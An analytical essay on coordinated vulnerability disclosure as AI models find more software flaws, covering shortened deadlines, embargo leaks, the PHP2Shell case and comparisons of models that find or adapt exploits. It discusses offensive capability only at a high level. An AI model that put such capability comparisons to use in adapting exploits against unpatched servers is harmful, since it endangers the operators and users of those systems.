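An earlier edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that during the ten days in October when OpenAI's model was searching the Linux kernel, other contributors fixed more than 100 kernel flaws of the same general kind, and people were publicly discussing about 300 more. These figures give a sense of how many people are searching the same code, but they don't measure how often searchers find the same flaw, because the flaws were different from OpenAI's.

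Anthropic's public ledger comes closest to providing a current rediscovery rate. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 1,654 findings that Anthropic had marked as duplicates by November. That is 4.4% of everything its models had flagged, or 22.5% of the 7,349 findings in the ledger. The larger share is more informative, because people had not yet checked most of the findings outside the ledger. But a duplicate might be a flaw that somebody had reported years earlier, or one that two of Anthropic's own scans had both found. The count also doesn't show how quickly the second finder arrived, so 22.5% can't be treated as an update to the 2017 rates. Anthropic says that rediscovery is rising but gives no figure.

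However, there is some evidence that strong tools looking at the same program don't always find the same flaws. The two AI testing products that Doyensec compared had only three findings in common, though this was partly because only one of them could read the code.

Ablon pointed out in 2017 that low overlap between searchers' findings also has a drawback for defenders. If two searchers rarely find the same flaw, a secret is safe for a long time, but there are also a great many flaws, so fixing one does little to hinder an attacker who has found others. More overlap makes the embargo less safe but each fix more useful, because the fix removes a flaw that the attacker probably had or would soon have found.

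### The new deadlines

During 2026 several organisations decided that 90 days was too long.

| Organisation | Earlier rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Private handling | Immediate disclosure of flaws that AI appears to have found |
| GNOME, a desktop for Linux | 90 days | 30 days, for reports from 1 August 2026 |
| Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 after a fix | 90 days in total, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 |
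| Anthropic | 90 days | 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, for reports from 1 January 2027 |

The kernel developers reason that if an AI tool can find a flaw, attackers probably know about it already. Michael Catanzaro, who has run GNOME's security tracking since 2020, thinks immediate disclosure is too harsh because maintainers may feel pressured to rush a fix. He chose 30 days mainly because of how GNOME's maintainers work, not because of attackers. Help Net Security's *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure window* reports that they tend to fix a valid flaw within a few weeks or leave it alone until the deadline, so the last two months of secrecy achieved almost nothing.

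Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that the old rules assumed that people wrote fixes at human speed and that rediscovery was unlikely. The company is cutting its deadline for serious flaws to 30 days. It will go to a coordinator if a maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days, instead of 30, and publish full details 30 days after a fix, instead of 45. It will still negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and for flaws in internet standards. Maintainers get 30 more days to fix serious flaws that have already passed the old deadline, which was three times as long as the new one, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* notes.

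Project Zero made the largest change. It will now publish each flaw a set number of days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has finished the fix. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one. The team has also dropped the extra 30 days it used to wait after a fix, because attackers can now work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately.

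The new rule rewards quick vendors. Whether a vendor shipped a fix on day 47 or day 83, the details used to stay secret for another 30 days. Under the 90-day rule, they stay secret for 43 days after the earlier fix but only seven after the later one. Under the 30-day rule, a vendor that needs 47 days ships its fix 17 days after the details become public.

Silvanovich refuses to vary the deadline by severity, because a vulnerability's severity "does not affect the likelihood that it will be discovered by attackers". That may be too strong, because attackers search where the reward is greatest, and a flaw that gives control of a server probably attracts more of them than one that leaks a few bytes. Anthropic's two deadlines fit that view better, though a single deadline is easier to automate, and automation is one of Project Zero's aims.

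### Whether maintainers can keep up

The security researcher Marcus Hutchins objects that the deadlines add pressure on people who are already under too much. "Eventually, the software maintainers are just going to burn out and give up," he warns in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. By then, VulnCheck had counted 100,000 new vulnerabilities for 2026, more than double the total for 2025. Vendors whom Project Zero consulted worried that a strict deadline might push them to fix a reported flaw before a worse one without a deadline, or lead some of them to stop trying.

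Silvanovich replies that volunteers are already fast enough. Of the flaws that Project Zero reported to volunteer-run projects in 2026, all but one were fixed in under 30 days, and the other took 31. Anthropic, by contrast, had reported 5,087 flaws by 2 November and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight.

Both can be true, because Project Zero sends relatively few reports, each with a demonstrated security impact, while 3,225 of Anthropic's reports went out without the outside check. Silvanovich says that vendors may reasonably treat poor reports differently. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer tool included in a huge number of programs, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He had examined 34 of them by 6 November, and 19 of those were not vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Many of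 Anthropic's reports were also recent, so there had been less time to fix the flaws.

Stenberg thinks some AI reports are useful. Earlier in 2026 he said that good reports had replaced the junk curl used to get, at a rate that put the project "under serious load". A volunteer can dismiss junk quickly, but a good report takes hours of work. Catanzaro announced that he would stop logging new GNOME reports on 1 November. The work had worn on him after more than five years, and nobody had agreed to take over when he made the announcement.

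A short deadline reduces users' exposure if it makes maintainers fix flaws faster. If maintainers are already working as fast as they can, an earlier deadline gives everybody the details of an unfixed flaw. At RAND's rediscovery rate, that would be much worse for users, because it would turn a risk of about 1% into a certainty. If hostile rediscovery is nearly certain within a month, early disclosure does little extra harm and at least warns users. Nobody has a good estimate of the rate for ordinary flaws in 2026, so Project Zero's gradual schedule seems wiser than an immediate cut. Anthropic gives maintainers about six weeks' notice, but it includes a proposed fix with its reports where it can.

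### Leaks by people who were told

An embargo can also fail because somebody who knows about the flaw leaks it. This becomes more likely as more people are told. If a vendor tells 100 companies, and each has a 99.9% chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.999^100, or about 90%.

Microsoft has a programme that gives security companies advance details of its monthly fixes, so that their products can block attacks as soon as the fixes come out. In May 2025 a researcher demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, at a hacking contest in Berlin. Microsoft told companies in the programme about the flaw in the two weeks before it released a fix on 8 July. Attackers were trying to exploit SharePoint the day before the fix, and Microsoft later attributed much of the attacks to groups linked to China.

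Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked the details. Public evidence doesn't show whether one did, and the attackers might have found the flaw themselves. But in August 2025 Microsoft stopped sending working demonstrations of flaws to partners in countries, including China, that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. It had expelled a Chinese company from the programme in 2012 for leaking.

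Since September 2021, Chinese law has required makers of network products to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. Few vendors can fix a flaw that quickly, so the ministry learns of many flaws before they are fixed. The rule also forbids people to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging library used in much of the world's business software, and Alibaba reported it to the library's maintainers. The ministry suspended its cooperation with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told it promptly. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to Chinese state groups' increased use of zero-days.

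The European Union introduced its own reporting duty on 11 September 2026, under the Cyber Resilience Act. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. This creates a much smaller leak risk than the Chinese rule does, because it covers only flaws that some attacker already knows. Still, dozens of security experts warned in 2023, while the law was being negotiated, that a government collection of unfixed flaws would be a tempting target for spies and that government agencies might exploit the flaws themselves. If a flaw leaked, a second group of attackers could do a lot of damage with it even if the first had been using it sparingly.

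Embargoed flaws may also leak through AI services. A contributor to a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) pointed out that maintainers now use public AI models to write fixes and advisories, and that providers may train on what users type. A later user of the same model might then find the flaw more easily. This seems unlikely during a 30-day embargo, since a company takes months to train and release a model. A better reason to keep embargoed flaws out of a public service is that somebody who broke into the provider's stored conversations could read them immediately.

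### What a training halt would do to rediscovery

A training halt would have little effect on leaks by insiders and governments, but it would change how often others rediscover a flaw. That rate depends on how many people search the code and how likely each search is to find the flaw. Under a halt, new models could no longer make each search more likely to succeed, though better scaffolds still could. A halt would not limit the number of people searching, which would grow as the best existing models became cheaper and open-weight models caught up.

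Model parity would also end the head start that now protects some embargoes. If only the newest closed models can find a flaw, attackers are unlikely to rediscover it until open-weight models catch up. Open-weight models currently lag by 4 to 7 months, which is longer than a 90-day embargo. At parity, attackers would have a model as good as the one that found the flaw.

Equally capable models would not find identical flaws, because even two runs of the same model can take different paths through a program. But defenders tend to find the flaws that are easiest to find. Suppose half the flaws in a program are easy, with a 10% chance each of being found in one search, and the other half are hard, with a 0.1% chance each. About 99% of the flaws a defender finds in one search will be easy ones. A flaw the defender has just reported is then about twice as likely as a random one to turn up in an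 attacker's next search with the same model, and after a few dozen such searches somebody will almost certainly have found it.

The rate could fall again in the long run. If maintainers fixed most of the easy flaws, the remaining ones would be hard for anyone to find, and a defender who found one could expect it to stay secret. That would not happen soon, since maintainers have so far fixed one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported.

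A halt to new AI models couldn't bring back the conditions of 2017, because models well below today's best already find many flaws. In June 2026 a researcher known as bikini published more than 30 exploits for open-source projects without warning the maintainers. The researcher wrote that the work had used GPT-5.3 and that a better model would have helped only marginally. Attackers began exploiting one of the flaws, in the networking library libssh2. Another researcher had reported the same flaw to VulnCheck through the normal channels.

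So for a year or more, a halt would probably raise the rate of rediscovery for companies that now get the best models early. It would make much less difference to a project such as HAProxy, whose maintainer already gets reports of the same flaw from several strangers in a week.

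## What did the PHP2Shell case show about all three advantages?

Public source code, attack monitoring and secrecy all mattered in the two-month PHP embargo of 2026. About 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known run on PHP. On 21 October, PHP's developers released fixes for two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in.

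### A fault that nobody could exploit

In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab carried out the first outside audit of PHP in years. The budget covered only the most critical parts of the code, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). Around that time, a developer noticed a problem in how PHP handled running out of memory. PHP dropped its current task and jumped to its clean-up routine, which could then treat half-built data as complete.

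ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026) summarises a post-mortem by the PHP Foundation, which oversees the language. The security team then drafted several fixes but feared the consequences of publishing a wrong one and had plenty of other work. The repair stalled and restarted for months, which the Foundation blames on a structural failure in its decision-making and resources. The Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*.

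In 2026 the Foundation formed a larger security team and began using AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI to check reports. At its request, the Californian security firm Calif started an audit with OpenAI's tools on 30 July. On 11 August Calif researcher Ryan Austin, using GPT-5.6 Sol, reported that the old memory fault let an attacker run code remotely. OpenAI's researchers reported the same root cause that day. Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, began separate work on 19 August and reported its findings five days later, according to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos*.

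Calif took 12 days to answer a question that had been open for two years. Wiz's researchers say in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) that the flaws were decades old and that proving them exploitable was "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve". In IT Brew's *Massive PHP flaw highlights cybersecurity challenges in the AI era*, security consultant Joseph Perry said that if time and complexity were the only obstacles, both were "soluble just by turning them into a compute bill".

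Daniel Card, another consultant, says in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that a human, building on the earlier bug, decided where the model should look. None of these accounts mentions anyone giving an older model the same lead, so it is hard to tell how much of the 12 days' progress came from GPT-5.6 Sol and how much from a skilled person telling it where to look.

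### From 11 August to 21 October

OpenAI says the work took two months because the fix required major changes to PHP's engine. PHP's maintainers led the work, and the Foundation says a person made every decision and worked on every patch, while AI helped check reports and group those with the same cause. OpenAI and its partners also brought in several US agencies, some foreign governments and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the web. Linux distributions received the patches early, and everyone was to publish on 22 October.

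The plan failed in its last few days. The times below are in UTC, and most come from the Foundation's post-mortem, as reported in Fastly's *PHP2Shell*. Fastly, which also carries and filters web traffic, added observations from its own network. The entries about Amazon come from Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

| When | What happened |
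|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's honeypots |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers start circulating online, without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP's developers announce the coming fixes and move the release forward a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its exploit working, then deletes it |
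| 21 October, about 02:00 | New exploit attempts reach Amazon's honeypots |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, which distributes ready-built software, publishes images containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes |

One of the first leaks came from a self-employed consultant who posted the catalogue numbers on the forum Hacker News to warn other PHP users. In Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the consultant apologises and explains that a contact had said there was no embargo, and had heard the same from their own source. Somewhere along that chain, people passed on the news without mentioning the embargo. Within hours, a researcher posted supposedly full details and two demonstrations, though iTnews, in *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo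 is broken* (2026), could not confirm that the demonstrations worked.

### Millions of attempts and few break-ins

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the company saw thousands of exploit attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and eventually millions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider taking offline anything they couldn't fix immediately. The Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline for a while, as did the Australian government's cyber security site, which carried the official advice on the flaws.

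Confirmed break-ins were much rarer. The security company Sophos reported one but withdrew the report on 22 October after a closer look, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reports that the first confirmed successful attack was against honeypots run by the researcher Adel Karimi.

The worst known damage was to firewalls, the devices that block intruders from a network. Some models have an administrators' web page that runs on PHP. On 26 October, Dream Research reported that attackers had taken full control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, according to a review of the month by the security company Hacktron. Two belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Palo Alto's threat researchers verified the attackers' tools and the reported results.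 Attacks on Check Point gateways began on 30 October, some with destructive tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

Three weeks after the fix, Card said he had seen no sign of mass exploitation, but that nobody can see the whole internet and earlier break-ins may still come to light.

Tom's Hardware reported that nearly 73% of PHP installations ran versions the project no longer supports, including 7.7% still on PHP 5, whose support ended in 2018. The share without a fix was smaller, because some Linux distributions repair old versions themselves, and PHP's security team published source code fixes for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1. Still, Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) cites data from Censys, a company that scans the internet, showing that more than half of 50 million exposed servers had no patch on 19 November.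 Akamai, another company that carries and protects web traffic, puts estimates of exposure at between two and five million machines. These counts differ so much that they must measure different things, but by any of them attackers had far more targets than they used.

### Hacktron's test of five models

A PHP2Shell exploit has to match the server's build of PHP, the extensions loaded and the software in front of PHP, so one that works on one server usually fails on the next. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* tested how well five AI models could make that adjustment. Each started with the same working exploit and had to adapt it to an isolated server running MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. The models could reach the server only through the web, as a real attacker would.

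| Model | Outcome | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Succeeded | 3 h 28 min | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Succeeded | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 | Failed, though it ran code on a local copy | over 20 h | $26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Failed | over 20 h | $4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Failed | over 18 h | $120 |

Both closed models succeeded and all three open-weight models failed. Kimi cost about as much as the closed models and never completed the first step.

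Hacktron also let Mythos attempt a public challenge in which an organiser had left a Bitcoin key on a vulnerable server. Many people took the challenge as proof that the danger was exaggerated. Mythos started from exploits that Hacktron already had for several PHP versions, and had an attack working on a near-identical copy of the server in under two hours. It never got into the real server, which rival contestants kept crashing, and somebody else won.

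Hacktron suggests that this gap helps explain why there were so few break-ins, since most criminals can use open-weight models freely but would be watched or refused if they tried the same thing on a closed one. Its second explanation is that stolen data is hard to sell and hacking can lead to prison. The test covers one target and reports a single result per model, and GLM-5.3, which had come close, might have succeeded in a 30-hour run. A skilled criminal steering GLM-5.3 might also get it past the point where it got stuck.

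The firewall attackers adapted the exploit, whether or not they had a frontier model. Dream Research found signs of AI-assisted tools on their infrastructure but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. Cybernews reports that the group that breached the government-affiliated network is suspected of having links to China. Firewalls may also have been easier targets than websites, because a manufacturer ships the same build to thousands of customers, so one adapted exploit could work on many of their firewalls.

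### Reading the source was not enough

Attackers could read every line of PHP that the maintainers could. If Wiz worked from the public code, as its independent discovery suggests, five days and a good model were enough to find the flaws without inside help. The one thing only the maintainers knew was that something went wrong when memory ran out. They had known this since 2024, but for most of two years they had too few people to act on it.

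They also had the authority to change the engine, but doing so took far longer than finding the flaw and left other flaws in the surrounding code. On 19 November the project fixed 18 more vulnerabilities, seven of them critical, although they need unusual settings or set-ups to exploit. Using frontier models tuned for security work, depthfirst found one of the critical ones in code that several well-equipped teams had been examining since the summer.

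### The attack that nobody noticed for four days

Amazon's honeypots recorded an exploit attempt before anyone outside the embargo was supposed to know of the flaws. However, Mynet's *Dünyayı alarma geçirmişti! 'PHP' krizinde çarpıcı detay* reports that Amazon's analysts found the attempt only on 21 October, when they went back through old records. The Foundation didn't hear of the attempt before Amazon published, so it had no influence on the release date.

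The delay is understandable because honeypots receive hostile traffic all day, and a PHP2Shell attack gives analysts no fixed text to search for. Fastly explains that this is because the attack works by making a request fail at the wrong moment. An analyst had to know about the flaw already to recognise an attempt, and Symantec's records of old zero-days had the same limitation. The traffic was still hard to interpret after the release. Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after PHP2Shell, and the senders had labelled about a third of them as defensive checks.

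If someone at Amazon had known on 17 October what to look for, PHP might have released the fix four days sooner. So people who run large monitoring networks are good candidates for early notice of an embargoed flaw. But notifying them would enlarge the group that knows about the flaw, and it was already hard to keep information within the group during the PHP embargo.

Amazon says in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) that it doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws. The leaks in the post-mortem don't explain it because they all came later. Either someone inside the embargo talked or someone outside it found the same flaws. The second is quite believable, since three teams had already found them in 13 days. Amazon also couldn't tell whether the attempt would have worked on a real server.

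### What the embargo bought

The fix came 71 days after Calif's report. By then distributions had packages ready and Cloudflare had filtering rules for all its customers, including those on free plans. The embargo ended poorly, with an open leak that lasted 23 hours, but it was still a good one because the known break-ins came after the fix and the alternatives would have been worse. Under Project Zero's upcoming 30-day rule, the details would have become public on 10 September, about six weeks before anyone had a fix to install. The kernel developers' policy of immediate disclosure would have exposed PHP users for the full 71 days.

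Akamai blames people with privileged knowledge who raced to be first with the news. It points out that an embargo has no legal force and works only because each participant agrees to keep quiet for a time about what it knows. A company that treats early access as marketing gains a day of attention but leaves everyone outside the embargo exposed for longer. Akamai accepts that one vendor was right to confirm the leak while withholding technical details, but condemns the researcher who published a demonstration before the release.

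The criticism fits that researcher better than it fits the others. The consultant had been misinformed, and Calif's video was a mistake. Chainguard released the fix early on purpose. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that he decided to do so after talking to several other researchers, and that he released the fix to everyone, not only customers. The scanning had started before Chainguard's release, so the release can't have caused it. But most people get PHP from their Linux distribution or hosting company, and Chainguard's early images gave attackers six hours to study the fix while those people had nothing to install.

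OpenAI turned the experience into a proposal for handling flaws that affect many products at once, which Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* describes. It has five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, then write and test a fix. They also have frontier models look for ways around the fix and for similar flaws.
2. Affected organisations get a head start. A distributor might adapt the fix to older versions, for example, while a security company writes filtering rules.
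3. The responders bring in governments.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and keep helping operators install the fix.

Maintainers decide which organisations to tell about a flaw early, based on how many others each one protects, how long it needs to act and whether it can keep a secret. Each organisation gets only the information it needs to do its job. The group reconsiders the disclosure date if the flaw leaks, if attackers start using it or if work on the fix stalls.

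Sharing information only with those who need it would probably have helped with PHP, although a catalogue number alone was enough to start the rush. The plan has no penalty for a participant who publishes early, and its trigger for active attacks works only if somebody notices them. The fourth stage also gives more people the information just before publication, which is when the PHP embargo failed. OpenAI recognises the problem and asks maintainers and operators how to weigh early notice against the risk of leaks. It also asks whether governments or operators should be allowed to use a vulnerability to patch systems that they own or manage but can no longer log in to. None of the five stages needs a model more capable than today's.

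OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools for organisations with few resources, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. The Foundation, however, asked for steady funding for experienced engineers, whom it says AI can't replace.

### If training had stopped earlier, or stopped now

This case gives some support to people who fear a halt in AI training. The maintainers had the source code and a two-year lead, but the bug stayed unfixed until a stronger model showed what an attacker could do with it. If training had stopped before GPT-5.6 Sol, the bug might still be unfixed, and a government that kept training could have found the exploit while PHP's security team still didn't know how urgent the bug was.

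Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) raises the argument that the flaws might have stayed practically harmless if nobody had trained a stronger model. This argument goes a little too far, because Wiz placed the exploit at the edge of human ability, which a patient and well-funded team can sometimes reach.

If work on new AI models halted now, defenders would still have GPT-5.6 Sol and the better models released since. They could do for another neglected project what Calif did for PHP, if someone commissioned the audit and had the staff to fix the flaws it found.

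The danger to a forgotten server running PHP 7.2, which has no fix from the project, depends more on attackers' models. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol would arrive between late November 2026 and late February 2027, counting from the start of Calif's audit on 30 July. GLM-5.3's failure suggests the lag may be longer for work this difficult. A halt would protect that server for longer only if it also stopped open-weight developers from catching up.

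## How much can defenders find without newer models?

As with the PHP audit, most accounts of flaws found by AI make it impossible to tell how much the newer model contributed. A search can improve because the model or the scaffold is better, or because somebody pays for more runs, and usually all of these change at once. A training halt would stop only the improvement in models.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of finding a certain flaw each time it searches a program. After 20 runs, the chance that it has found the flaw is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, and after 100 runs it is over 99%. A better scaffold might raise the 5% by showing the model the right part of the code or letting it test its guesses, and a better model would raise it too. But if the model can't follow the reasoning needed to find the flaw, its chance per run may be close to zero, and 100 runs will be hardly better than one. A halt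 on new models would keep defenders from using AI to find the flaws that today's models can't find with any scaffold or budget defenders could afford.

Developers can improve an existing model through post-training, which is further training that sharpens skills such as coding. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Zhipu says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. A halt would have to cover post-training too, which would be hard to police because anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep training it.

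### Firefox before and after Mythos Preview

The best evidence that newer models matter comes from Firefox. Firefox 148 included fixes for 22 security flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and Firefox 150, about two months later, included fixes for 271 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found. Both figures come from an announcement by Mozilla, the browser's maker, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). The newer model found twelve times as many flaws in largely the same code, even though the older one had searched first and could have found the easy ones.

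The two numbers came from different amounts of effort. The 22 flaws came from a two-week project by Anthropic, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Mythos helped Mozilla find 271 Firefox vulnerabilities ahead of Firefox 150*. Mozilla's engineers then built their own scaffold, which they describe in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). In earlier years they had asked GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to read risky code and report mistakes, but the models raised too many false alarms to be useful. The new scaffold lets a model write a test case and run it, so most wrong guesses fail without taking up anyone's time. Many copies run in parallel on separate machines, each searching one file.

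Mozilla's staff did not know in advance where the flaws were. They used their own judgement and automated signals to choose which files and functions the model should search. The prompt was, in effect, "this code contains a bug; find it." Choosing the code this way narrows the search a good deal, but a chosen file could still have nothing wrong with it.

The engineers first tried the scaffold with Opus 4.6. They had it look for sandbox escapes, flaws that let an attacker who has taken over the isolated process that displays a web page break out into the rest of the browser. It found an "impressive amount" of them, by Mozilla's account, before Mythos Preview arrived. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, and 60 to 70 in both February and March 2026. In April it fixed 423:

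| How the bug came to light | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in the same scaffold | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mozilla says only that the middle three groups each made up roughly a third of 111 bugs. On these figures, Mythos Preview found about eight times as many bugs as all the other models in the same scaffold. The comparison isn't fair, because a team that has just received a stronger model will naturally give it most of the work, and Mozilla doesn't say how many runs each model got. Mozilla credits both the models and its improved methods for the change, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

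I think the model accounts for a large part of the jump, since the scaffold already worked in March and fixes rose sixfold in April. Mozilla could measure this directly by running Opus 4.6 on the code from before Firefox 150, with the April scaffold and the budget that Mythos Preview had, and counting how many of the 271 bugs it finds. The fixes are public, and Opus 4.6 came out before any of the April ones, so they can't have been in its training data. Mozilla says swapping models in its scaffold is trivial.

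Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, but it assigns a high rating when a crash looks dangerous, without building an exploit to check. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of protection.

One of those layers worked well against the model. Outside researchers had escaped the sandbox by altering shared objects in the browser's most privileged process, and Mozilla responded by locking those objects by default instead of fixing each case separately. In the logs of the AI search, its engineers found many attempts to use this route, all of them blocked. Design changes like this need no new model, and they protect against flaws that nobody has found yet.

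### One scan of curl

People who argue that Mythos Preview was nothing special usually cite Stenberg's experience with curl. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), on daniel.haxx.se, he describes how someone with access to the model scanned curl's source code for him and sent a report on 6 May. The scan covered 178,000 lines, and nobody pointed it at a known flaw. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg and his colleagues spent some hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty further bugs, with almost no false alarms.

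Stenberg says that tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. He concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing", but allowed that the model might be a little better and might do much better on other code. He also stressed that all modern models are good at finding flaws, and that any project that has not yet used them will probably find a great many.

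Later events make the scan look worse than Stenberg thought at the time. His *curl on OSS-Scanner* counts 81 vulnerabilities that the project had confirmed in 2026 by November. In late May he expected the year's total to reach 30 by midsummer, so roughly 50 came afterwards. Some may be in code written after the scan, but curl changes gradually, so most probably are not. All of the hundreds of reports the project had received in recent months involved AI in some way. Many people with ordinary access to models therefore found dozens of flaws that one pass by the most celebrated model had missed.

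The curl scan is poor evidence that little was left to find, and poor evidence of Mythos Preview's limits, because one run isn't enough to tell what twenty would find. It does suggest that a new model helps less on code that many other tools have already searched. Firefox is far larger than curl, and its developers had only just begun to search it with AI agents that could test their own guesses.

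In November, Anthropic sent curl 45 reports from OSS-Scanner, its free service that checks open-source projects. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it described. The acceptance rate was low partly because the project decided to raise its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

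The severity of the flaws matters more than their number. When Stenberg wrote in May, every vulnerability found in curl over the last few years had been low or medium severity, and the most recent serious one dated from October 2023. If that has held, today's tools are finding plenty of flaws in curl but few that an attacker would want. Stenberg attributes this to decades of careful work, which most projects haven't had.

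### Small models and famous flaws

AISLE, the security firm where Baloo works, has made the most detailed case that the model matters less than the system around it. Stanislav Fort, its founder and chief scientist, used two flaws that Anthropic had cited when presenting Mythos Preview. One was a 17-year-old error in FreeBSD, a free operating system, that let an outsider take over a machine through its file-sharing service. The other was a 27-year-old error in OpenBSD, a related system, that let an outsider crash it. AISLE sells a system that finds and repairs flaws using various companies' models, so it gains if customers believe that the model matters less.

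In the first test, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models the flawed FreeBSD function and some explanation of where its input came from. All eight found the error, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens (the chunks of text that models process). Results varied widely on the OpenBSD flaw, which depends on an arithmetic overflow. One small open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the complete chain of events, while another, Qwen3 32B, called the code robust.

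These models were each given a single function, already chosen from millions of lines of code, and some prompts hinted at the kind of arithmetic to consider. Fort accepts that the results are an upper limit on what the models would do in a real search. After publication, a reader gave one of the models the repaired function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b cleared it every time, and three of the others never did. A model that flagged every function would also have detected the FreeBSD flaw, so detecting it doesn't by itself show that a model can tell flawed code from safe code.

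In a second test, Fort, in *System Over Model*, removed most of the help. He wrote a simple scanner that sends a model every file in a code base. The model first writes a short security briefing on the file, then searches it for flaws. It next reviews its own findings over several rounds, in which it can search the rest of the code for evidence, and makes a final decision on each. The model can't run any code. Three of the models took part in both tests, so the effect of the change can be compared on the FreeBSD flaw:

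| Model | Given the function: found the flaw | Given the function: cleared the repair | Given the file, with review: found the flaw | Given the file, with review: cleared the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The sample is tiny, but GPT-OSS-20b's results make sense. It sometimes missed the flaw in a 1,653-line file, and the rounds of review eliminated its false alarms. If each run has a two-in-three chance of success, three independent runs would find the flaw at least once 96% of the time, at very little cost.

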